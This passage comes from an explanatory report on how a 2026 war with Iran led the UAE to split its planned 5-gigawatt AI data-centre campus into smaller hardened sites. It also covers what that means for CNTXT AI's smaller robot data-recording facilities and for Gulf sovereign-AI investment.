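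The 2026 war with Iran has already changed the UAE's largest AI project, a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus. Six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country will build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile one. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, also said in a speech that the country was reviewing its data centres, energy facilities and logistics hubs (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba*).

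CNTXT AI announced its plan after the revision became public, and no report links the war to any change in the plan. The original campus would have covered about 9,000 times the area of CNTXT AI's 30,000 square feet, so the robot sites are much less obvious targets. They are also easier to replace. AgiBot fitted out a building of similar size in just over a month, and CNTXT AI could keep copies of its recordings in another country, though that would weaken its claim to keep data under UAE control.

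Opinions about the war's effect on investment are mostly optimistic. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Alexander (2026) argues that the region is still well placed. In The National's May article, Leandri and NVIDIA's regional director, Marc Domenech, said the conflict had made sovereign AI more important, but both work for companies that sell it. Renewed fighting would be more likely to disrupt CNTXT AI's work than to destroy the buildings. Hotels might empty, and foreign engineers and customers might stay away. Contributors in other countries could keep recording, which would help the company survive but do little for the UAE's control over AI.
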